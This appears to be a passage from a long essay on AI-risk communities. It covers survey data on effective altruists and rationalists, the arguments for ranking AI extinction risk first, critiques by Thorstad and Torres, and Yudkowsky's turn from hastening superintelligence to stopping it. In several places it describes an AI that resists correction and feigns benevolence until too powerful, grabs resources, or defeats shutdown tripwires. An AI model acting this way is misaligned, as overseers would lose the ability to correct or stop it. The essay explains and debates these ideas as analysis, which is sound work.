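The respondents also divided the movement's resources among causes. On average, they allocated about 37% to people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, which here included global catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. Those who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement allocated 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to people in the near term, while the less engaged allocated 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to people in the near term.

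Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Perhaps people become concerned about AI risk as they spend time among others who worry about it, which could be seen as social pressure or as learning. Or perhaps those who already worry about AI find more to do in the movement, while those who care about poverty leave for ordinary charities. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Working full time on a cause was the main approach to doing good for 42% of the highly engaged and 12% of the rest, so the movement's staff probably rank AI higher than its average supporter does.

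Longtermism explains only part of this ranking. Respondents who thought that effects on the very long-term future matter most tended to rate AI risk higher, but answers across the whole sample formed two clusters, one for that idea and one against. Average support for it fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the priority given to AI risk rose. Pedersen and Moss also found that people who gave AI a high priority were less willing to defer to mainstream experts. On average, respondents were mildly sceptical that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds, an idea much closer to the old transhumanist hopes.

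A February 2026 poll covered 59 attendees of a single event who agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. These figures are close to LessWrong's, but neither question was limited to AI, so a pandemic or nuclear war could count too. People who attend such an event may also be more worried than those who don't.

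### What has changed since the 2000s

| Survey | Male | Atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTA members, 2003–2007 | 90% | 62% | 22–23% |
| Terasem, 2012 | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| IEET, 2013 (technoprogressives only) | 91% | 60% | 14% |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 92% | 89% | 28% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 69% | not asked | 7% |

The sex ratio among transhumanists and rationalists has hardly changed in two decades, though the LessWrong figure counts sex at birth. On LessWrong, 81% of respondents were male at birth and also identified as men. Effective altruism has always had a larger share of women, who made up 23% of its respondents in 2014 and 26% in 2024. Most respondents in each group are white, at 85% in the Terasem survey, 78% on LessWrong and 75% among effective altruists (down from 83% in 2018).

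The members have got older. The average effective altruist was 27 in 2014. The average has risen since then partly because the same people have aged, but also because newcomers are older, at about 28 compared with 25 in the early years. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) reports that Astral Codex Ten's readers average 37.6, still younger than the average of 50 in a general survey of Americans.

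Most of the apparent growth in fear of extinction between the Terasem and LessWrong surveys comes from differences between the surveys. Under 4% of Terasem's respondents predicted extinction, while the median estimate of its probability on LessWrong was 30%. But Terasem's respondents had to choose a single prediction, so someone who gave the Singularity a 60% chance and extinction a 30% chance would have picked the Singularity. The two surveys also reached different people. The effective altruists' ratings are better evidence of a real change, because that survey has used much the same question in the same movement since 2015, although its sample also changes.

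### The libertarian label

In 2002 Hughes described much of transhumanist politics as a product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". That description fits the Extropians much better than the WTA. His own polls soon confirmed that the WTA's members were mostly male, but over half lived outside the United States and fewer than a quarter were libertarians.

Libertarians have remained a large minority among transhumanists and rationalists, probably several times their share of most electorates. Liberals outnumbered them 33% to 27% in the Terasem survey, where another 21% were socialists or Marxists. Liberals also outnumber libertarians on LessWrong today, and libertarians are scarce among effective altruists. In the IEET's survey, 58% of radical leftists supported Singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else, though no leftist who rejected transhumanism did.

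People's political labels overlap and change over time. The IEET let people choose several, and 14% of its technoprogressives also picked a libertarian or similar label, even though, as the IEET noted, the word "technoprogressive" began as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. Among effective altruists, the share on the left, rather than the centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024. One reader suggested that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals, so the survey's organisers looked at individuals who had answered both times. People on the left had dropped out at about the same rate as those on the centre-left, but 27% of the leftists who stayed had moved to the centre-left.

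These surveys counted every respondent equally, so they don't show who holds power. A movement can have mostly liberal members and a libertarian funder.

### One creed or several

Most members have no religion, but a quarter of the WTA's respondents were religious or spiritual in some sense, including Buddhists, Catholics, Muslims and pagans. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010. All of them supported the Transhumanist Declaration, and 77% were theists. On cultural questions 51% were progressive and 7% conservative, but on economic questions 21% were progressive and 35% conservative. Supporting the movement's programme therefore did not require its usual atheism or a single political outlook.

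Transhumanists strongly approve of enhancing human minds and bodies, and most expect progress to come from human effort. There is no such agreement on the beliefs that matter most for ranking AI first. Most transhumanists in the 2000s did not predict an abrupt upheaval by 2040, and LessWrong's readers range from mild concern to near despair about catastrophe. Effective altruists disagree about how important the far future is, and about 30% of them do not consider AI even a near-top priority.

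## The argument that puts AI extinction risk first

The case for ranking AI above every other problem has six premises. Superintelligence is possible, and it may arrive quickly. Its goals need not be humane. If people lose control of it, they may never get control back. A permanent loss outweighs a temporary one. So few people are working to prevent this permanent loss of control that extra work should do a lot of good.

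The case is spread across several founding texts. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that permanent losses deserve priority, and developed the point in a second paper a year later. Yudkowsky (2006) made most of the argument about AI in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008.

Putting AI first requires some specific beliefs about AI as well as the moral premises. When Bostrom listed the ways in which humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will shut down. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

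### Superintelligence is possible and may come quickly

Yudkowsky thought people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein instead of the difference between humans and mice. On a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human, the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. He answered the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns exist only because intelligent animals invented them.

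Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues called humanity the first and "possibly dumbest" species capable of producing a technological civilisation. Evolution was not directed at producing the best possible thinker, so it would be a coincidence if it had done so. The argument only requires machines that outdo people at the things that give people power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Such machines have become easier to imagine as AI systems have improved. The argument does not require general intelligence to be a single quantity that a machine could have more of, which some philosophers doubt.

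"Quickly" can mean that superintelligence will arrive soon, or that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The early arguments were cautious about the first claim. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so nobody could be confident that it would arrive within a few decades, but nobody could rule it out either. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that technological forecasts have too poor a record for anyone to put the chance of a breakthrough in their lifetime below, say, 1%. He applied this to both a cure for ageing and a Singularity, so the argument gives no reason to favour one over the other.

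Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that the easiest improvements come first and later ones are harder to find, which works against Good's feedback loop. They still expected rapid progress, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

### Its goals need not be humane

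Many people assume, perhaps wrongly, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what is good and therefore do it. Yudkowsky compared this to a mistake on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the mind of the observer. An alien with a completely different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. Someone who expects an AI to protect human life because human life is precious may be making the same mistake.

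Yudkowsky argued that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and that two AIs could be less alike than a person and a petunia. However, the size of that space does not show which minds engineers will build. Today's AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they are hardly random choices from it. Yudkowsky's other worry applies to them better. He feared that researchers would keep adding algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding how the combined system produced its behaviour, and would then believe without good reason that it was friendly.

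An AI with strange goals is not necessarily dangerous. Yudkowsky himself warned against assuming that an AI would do something just because it could. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. His examples included the inference that AI will wipe out humanity because it will be able to.

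Yudkowsky and colleagues filled this gap with an argument about resources, taken from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and people need some of those resources to live. An AI could therefore kill everyone by taking them, even if it hated no one. Bostrom gave the example of a person who asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The superintelligence turns all the matter in the solar system, including that person, into a giant calculator.

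Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to say which of the premises he denied, and Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This is a weak claim, since an AI that isn't automatically nice could still be easy to make nice. The disagreement is about how hard that would be. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI does not work as its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. As an example of the second, Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

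### Losing control could be permanent

People have learned to live with most dangers by trial and error. After a car crash, an epidemic or a nuclear accident, the survivors work out what went wrong. Bostrom pointed out that this cannot work for an existential risk, because no one would be able to learn from the error. People therefore have to prevent such disasters without ever having seen one.

A superintelligence might make its own mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, an AI that can foresee the results of changing its goals will usually choose to keep them. This is good if its goals are good, but an AI with bad goals has the same reason to resist correction, and might imitate benevolence until it is too powerful for anyone to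 correct. Bostrom would count a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential disaster even if people survived.

This premise depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If one system leaps ahead of the rest within weeks, its developers have to get its goals right the first time. If many systems improve over decades, people can see how the weaker ones fail, fix them, and use some systems to monitor others. People might still gradually and permanently lose control by handing over one decision after another, but they would have more chances to stop.

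### Bostrom's comparison of delay and extinction

Bostrom began his 2003 paper with an argument for developing technology quickly. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies contains ten trillion stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that settling these stars is delayed. If the inhabitants were minds running on computers, about 10²⁹ lives would be lost per second. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

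Bostrom then argued that such a person should care about safety instead. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total value. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains 1% of the total value in expectation, so it is worth the delay.

An extra percentage point of survival is in fact worth slightly more than a ten-million-year delay. If *p* is the chance of survival, *T* the length of the future and *d* the delay, the expected future is *p*(*T* − *d*), so the extra point makes up for a delay of 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). When *T* is a billion years, this is ten million years if the extra point makes survival certain, and longer if it doesn't. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. With a 75% chance of survival, the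 delay is about 13 million years.

A ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the future, so on these assumptions it is worth accepting if it improves the chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. In the 2002 paper he had proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used that phrase for the loss caused by delay, but later writers often use it for the loss of the whole future through extinction.

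The calculation assumes that value adds up across people and that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom noted that one can relax these assumptions a little, but a steady discount for time changes the answer. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, a billion years are worth about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because it makes a death matter less merely for happening later. The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will probably last a billion years.

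### Counting only people now alive

Someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist can still care about extinction. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. This version of the argument does not depend on longtermism, space settlement or digital minds.

Bostrom considered a similar version in 2003, in which extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this put extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which made it very important but not completely dominating. On this view, he wrote, there is no easy answer about where to focus, because it depends on where a particular person can do the most good.

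The argument also depends on the probability of extinction. At one in a thousand, the expected deaths fall to eight million, and at one in a million they fall to 8,000, fewer than many diseases cause in a year. In the billion-year version, a one-in-a-million risk is still an expected loss of a thousand years of humanity's future. People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree on the priority if they care equally about all future generations, but not if they count only people alive today.

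A donor needs to know how far a given effort would reduce the risk. Suppose that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $10 billion would save two million people. Two million is one in 4,000 of the world's eight billion people, so a $10 billion AI safety programme would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points to match the charity. That might be achievable if the risk is 10%, but if the risk is 0.01%, even removing it entirely would not be enough.

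The two versions also have very different implications for delay. If a friendly superintelligence would end disease and ageing, as many transhumanists hoped, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, which would justify a delay of about sixteen months. Bostrom wrote that someone who cares about existing people has to balance the risk that they will die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe will kill them.

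Part of the case for AI safety was that almost nobody was working on it. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Yudkowsky looked for major works on the risks of AI to cite and, as of January 2006, found none. Neglect matters because the first few researchers in a field can usually find easier and more important questions than the thousandth. But this premise becomes less true as more people act on it. AI companies and governments now employ safety researchers, so evidence from 2006 no longer supports the premise. Someone might accept all the other premises and still think that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

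### What surviving one century is worth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, tried to refute the astronomical version without rejecting its ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that future lives count. He then pointed out that surviving this century is worth little if something is likely to kill everyone in the next few centuries.

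His simplest model, which he took from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the centuries after this one is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

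The same mathematics gives Bostrom's figure of ten million years if the risk in later centuries is extremely low. The table shows the results of Thorstad's formula for different levels of later risk.

| Risk in each later century | Value of removing one percentage point of risk this century |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years of human existence |
| 2% | 50 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years |

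It is therefore awkward to argue both that the world is extremely dangerous and that making it slightly safer for a century has astronomical value. Thorstad tested several assumptions that might reconcile the two claims. If value grows steadily, so that the hundredth century is a hundred times as valuable as the first, then at a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If centuries are instead equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth five-ninths as much as the present century, and would require institutions that last for millions of years.

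Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Ord and others have defended, the most promising reply. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The argument can work even if the dangerous period is longer. Ten more centuries with a 20% risk in each would leave an 11% chance of reaching safety, and 11% of an astronomical number is still astronomical. But the risk afterwards must be tiny and stay tiny, a claim Thorstad considers poorly supported.

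Singularitarians have an unusual reason to believe that this may be the only century in which existential risk is high. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought that a friendly superintelligence could solve the other existential risks. On this argument, though, the astronomical value of AI safety depends on AI being powerful enough to protect humanity from everything else, possibly for a billion years. The upper rows of the table are the relevant ones for anyone who doubts that a technology could do this.

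Thorstad also argued in another paper, according to a *Summary* of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the leading models leave out morally relevant quantities and so exaggerate the value of reducing risk. A longtermist can reply that uncertainty about future risk strengthens the case for longtermism. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad on the same forum, compares two estimates of the annual risk of extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

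The optimistic possibilities dominate the average however unlikely they are. If there is just a 1% chance that later risk will fall to one in ten million per century, reducing today's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100,000 years.

### Tiny probabilities and present harm

Many people suspect a mistake when a small chance of an enormous benefit settles every decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose a stranger asks for money and promises to secure Bostrom's 10²³ lives for a single century. If the donor thinks the promise has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the donation saves 100 million lives in expectation, which is more than eliminating a 1% risk of death for everyone now alive would save. Yudkowsky described a problem of this kind in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging", though he did not think people should pay.

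The usual reply is that the risk from AI is far higher than one in a quadrillion. Bostrom thought total existential risk was at least 25%, and that even 1% would deserve very serious attention. He called the 25% figure his subjective opinion, did not derive it from data, and gave no separate figure for AI. The response to Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

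The case for working on AI risk depends on the chance that one's own work will prevent the disaster. If a thousand researchers together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each reduces it by about 1 in 100,000 on average. People accept odds like that in other joint efforts, such as vaccinating against a rare disease, so such low odds alone are no reason to ignore AI. Bostrom went much further when he wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonising space outweighs any effect on its timing. Someone can reject that claim as fanatical and still try to prevent a 1% risk of extinction.

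In the 2021 *Aeon* essay *Against Longtermism*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, warned that belief in an astronomically valuable future could justify terrible harm to people today. Counting expected lives can lead to that conclusion. Even if one counts only a single future century with 10²³ people in it, a policy that kills a million people would save more lives than it takes, in expectation, if it reduces the risk of losing that century by more than one part in a hundred million billion.

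Two passages in Bostrom's 2002 paper make the worry more concrete. In one, he wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics so far, though tragic for the people affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In the other, he argued that states should be ready to attack another country pre-emptively if it insisted on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere. He had in mind a case where persuasion had failed and extinction was otherwise very likely, and he wanted no more force than necessary. He also called Maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral objectives.

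A longtermist can consistently hold that it is wrong to kill innocent people even for a very good end. Most moral views limit what people may do for the sake of a large benefit, and caring about future generations doesn't require abandoning those limits. Torres worries that people who feel certain that everything is at stake may abandon those limits anyway. This worry is reasonable, especially because nobody can check whether a particular act of violence slightly reduced the risk of extinction.

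Even someone who rejects longtermism and counts only people now alive could argue that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies up to 80 million deaths. The longtermist version of the argument has no such limit, which makes it easier to abuse. The potential for abuse has no bearing on whether AI is likely to cause extinction.

### How fast AI could improve itself

In a separate critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) granted that AI might come close to human intelligence but denied that there was good reason to expect it to go far beyond that. He argued against a strong hypothesis, in which self-improvement makes AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

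Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow for most versions of this hypothesis. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Many defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

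He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research on chips became eighteen times less productive, so the industry had to spend far more to keep up the pace.

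These figures do not settle the question, because AI progress could increase the amount of research done as well as its difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability requires *k* times as much research as the one before, and that an AI with twice the ability does research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if *k* is below 2 and slows if it is above 2. For chips, an eighteen-fold rise in difficulty over about 21 doublings gives a *k* of about 1.1, well below 2.

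On those numbers, the history of chips is compatible with an explosion. The doubtful step is the assumption that an AI with twice the ability does twice the research. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double anyone's capacity for discovery, and researchers also have to wait for experiments and new factories. Yudkowsky recognised in 2013 that the question was unresolved. In *New report*, which introduced his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he proposed that each side write down the returns it assumed from further investment in intelligence, so that others could test those assumptions against history. Since then, AI systems have begun to do a substantial amount of AI research, which provides more direct evidence than research on drugs or crops.

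The case for worrying about extinction also does not require everything that Thorstad denies. Millions of copies of an AI no smarter than a good human scientist, each thinking several times as fast, might take control without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than a person. His critique does more damage to the idea that AI could take control too suddenly for anyone to react.

Speed is the premise people disagree about most. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and Thorstad was willing to grant near-human AI in one paper and the value of future lives in the other. Philosophers disagree deeply about what we owe future people, but someone who thinks we owe them nothing can still fear for the eight billion alive today. Anyone who doubts the speed also has reason to doubt the other premises, because a slower transition gives people more chances to notice bad goals and recover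 from mistakes.

A person's estimate of how likely a sudden intelligence explosion is can greatly affect their priorities. Suppose two people agree that the risk of extinction is 20% if an explosion happens and 1% if it doesn't. One gives an explosion a 50% chance, which makes the total risk 10.5%, or 840 million expected deaths. The other gives it a 1% chance, which makes the total about 1.2%, or 95 million. Both have reason to want more work on AI safety, but the second has much less reason to rank it above preventing pandemics or nuclear war. Most of the risk she sees comes from slower failures that people may have time to correct.

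## How the aim changed from hastening superintelligence to stopping it

In 2000, Yudkowsky expected a sudden intelligence explosion and wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He still expects an intelligence explosion, but now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, changed its aim with him, and both explained their reasons in writing at each stage.

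### The Principles and the Plan

The Singularitarian Principles of 2000, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, do more than define a word. Four of them bear directly on priorities.

Apotheosis is the hope that the Singularity will bring every human endless life and growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and said he was working to permanently end death, poverty, tyranny and every other evil. On this view, other good causes are parts of one larger project. He wrote that he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye, because he was already trying to help.

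Yudkowsky thought that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because a mind can have a conscience. He also thought that delaying it would leave people now living to die of old age, and that the coercion needed to enforce the delay would drive the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

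He then considered the worst case, in which people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He thought that everyone might still have reason to work towards this outcome, which he called a "Shiva-Singularity", because dying while bringing a better kind of mind into existence seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He found this much less attractive than Apotheosis and offered it only in case nothing better was possible, so it is unfair to quote the passage as a wish for extinction. But he clearly did not regard human survival as essential. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians' list in September 1998, expresses the same attitude, including a willingness to accept that the only reward for all the writer's service would be a painful death for himself and "for the entire human race".

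The principle of Intelligence helps to explain this attitude. Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality". He argued that earlier thinkers got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet invented the arguments they needed. People today are presumably in the same position, so they should leave the final answers to a better mind, which might be right even if it decided against humanity.

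Nonsuppression is the rule against trying to stop other people's technology. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would lead to a short global war, but he still opposed banning it. He argued that a ban would leave the work to rogue states, and that fear of one technology would spread to others, so a law on nanotechnology would soon lead to a law on AI. He also thought that transhumanists who tried to sabotage one another's favourite projects would all lose. He doubted that he knew enough to decide which research was dangerous, and compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

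In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020, and the uploading of human minds in 2040. To arrive before nanotechnology, AI would have to come at least ten years sooner, which he thought possible because money and programmers could speed it up. Uploading would have to come thirty years sooner, which he thought was basically impossible. He set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and preferred 2005. He wrote that, with the world at stake, nobody could be picky about what kind of Singularity they got.

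He expected opposition from governments and wanted Singularitarians to fight regulation of AI or, if they lost, to evade it. They could move the project to Australia or China, or go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He also warned against getting sidetracked by sociological or political problems.

### Making the AI friendly

The first version of the plan rested on an argument from 1997, which Yudkowsky later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It held that if life has no meaning, it does not matter what anyone does. People can therefore ignore that possibility when deciding what to do, and should act as though life has a meaning. They have failed to discover what it is, so they should build a superintelligence that can. On this view, objecting that it might kill everybody amounts to saying either that killing everybody is right or that nothing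 is right, and neither is a reason not to build it.

The argument leaves out the obvious possibility that human lives are worth a great deal but a superintelligence does not care. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that understood what is right would have to act on it, so he did not think he needed to give the AI good goals.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was less sure. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) classed AI as an existential risk and proposed ways to design goals that would stay benevolent as the AI rewrote itself. One was a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that had made 50,000 improvements to itself without human guidance would stop and call its programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 an emergency mechanism would shut it down if it was still running. He thought such devices would fail against an AI clever enough to notice them, so beyond a certain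 point the AI had to agree with its own safeguards.

None of this persuaded him to slow down. He predicted that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as much programming as the rest of it, so a careful project could keep up with a careless one. He also thought delay would make things worse, because more powerful computers would let less skilled people build an AI by brute force but would not help them make it friendly.

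He rejected regulation because he expected a committee to choose rules that sounded safe but did not work, such as unbreakable laws against harming humans. He rejected a ban because he thought there was no "we" that could agree to one. He argued that if humanity could agree to give up AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger, and he suggested abolishing nuclear weapons first as a test.

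He also warned that people who are frightened of a risk may choose a larger one. Suppose going ahead carries a 20% risk of extinction, while the alternative has a 5% chance of removing the danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk. The alternative's total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, but it may feel safer because it offers some chance of avoiding all danger.

In an FAQ for newcomers, Worley also rates the present chance of disaster as high, but says delay is not a good idea because the Singularity will save millions of lives. Worley asks frightened readers not to block the project, but to work on making the technology safe.

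### The reversal of 2002

Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write about a physical device that forces a particular outcome to occur. The device had no mind and had not evolved, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it restricted the future to a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

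This changed how Yudkowsky thought about AI. As long as he pictured an AI as a mind pursuing goals, he could imagine it reflecting on them and choosing wiser ones. But a process that merely steers towards some outcome need not reconsider it, and that outcome could be anything. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. To the extent that the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

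In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he realized he "had to stop". He had found good reasons to accept the risk of error in his earlier plans, but he saw that good reasons do not prevent a bad outcome, and that being safer than one's rivals does not help if every project is unsafe. He decided that nobody should start building a superintelligence until they knew the design was safe.

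He wrote this account of his own conversion six years afterwards, and admitted that he was not sure of the order of events or even the years. A reader who remembered the period replied that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, around the time of *Creating Friendly AI*. The documents fit a gradual shift. In 2001 he already took the danger seriously but still wanted to hurry, and the later insight removed his reason for hurrying.

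Others accepted the danger but not his conclusion. In the comments on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led somewhere good. AI companies and their critics still argue over much the same question.

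### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky still intended to build a superintelligence, but he now needed to decide what it should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that it work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is box B. Applying this to everyone means predicting how people would change their minds as they learned more, which nobody knows how to do. He wanted agreement to depend on strength of feeling as well as numbers, so that a firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take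 less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the system was supposed to shut down safely.

He wanted to protect the people then alive, to leave room for moral progress, and to keep a few programmers from imposing their values on everyone else. He called such programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no extra vote. In the Principles, humans were to accept the judgement of a superior intelligence even if it went against them. Now the superintelligence was to take its instructions from humans, but because these were to be wiser and better informed than any who exist, a critic can fairly say that greater intelligence still made the final decision.

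He had also come to expect extinction by default. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought a programmer careless enough to choose a goal like that would probably also botch the technical work and kill everyone. Building an AI that wiped out humanity was, in his view, much easier than building a friendly one, and it was getting easier every year as computers got faster.

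### From mathematics to politics

According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning from about 2006 to 2012. In 2013 it turned to "Agent Foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and think about itself.

One problem came from the earlier plans for an AI that improves itself, which would have to approve the design of its successor. If the successor will act on whatever it can prove, the AI needs to know that those proofs can be trusted. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, for every statement, that if it can prove the statement then the statement is true. An AI therefore cannot prove in general that the proofs of a successor using the same rules can be trusted. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called keeping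 a goal fixed through self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory, but nine years later his institute was studying why it was hard.

MIRI moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in that work too. Meanwhile, other laboratories were making rapid progress with neural networks, which nobody designs piece by piece and whose inner workings are hard to interpret. Researchers could not learn much about such systems from proofs about idealised reasoners.

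Yudkowsky made his pessimism public in 2022. On April Fools' Day he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival even if they stayed close to zero. Readers could treat the announcement as a joke because of its date, but that June he published a long and clearly serious list of reasons to expect disaster. The most important reason, already familiar, was that people must get the first dangerously capable system right on the first try.

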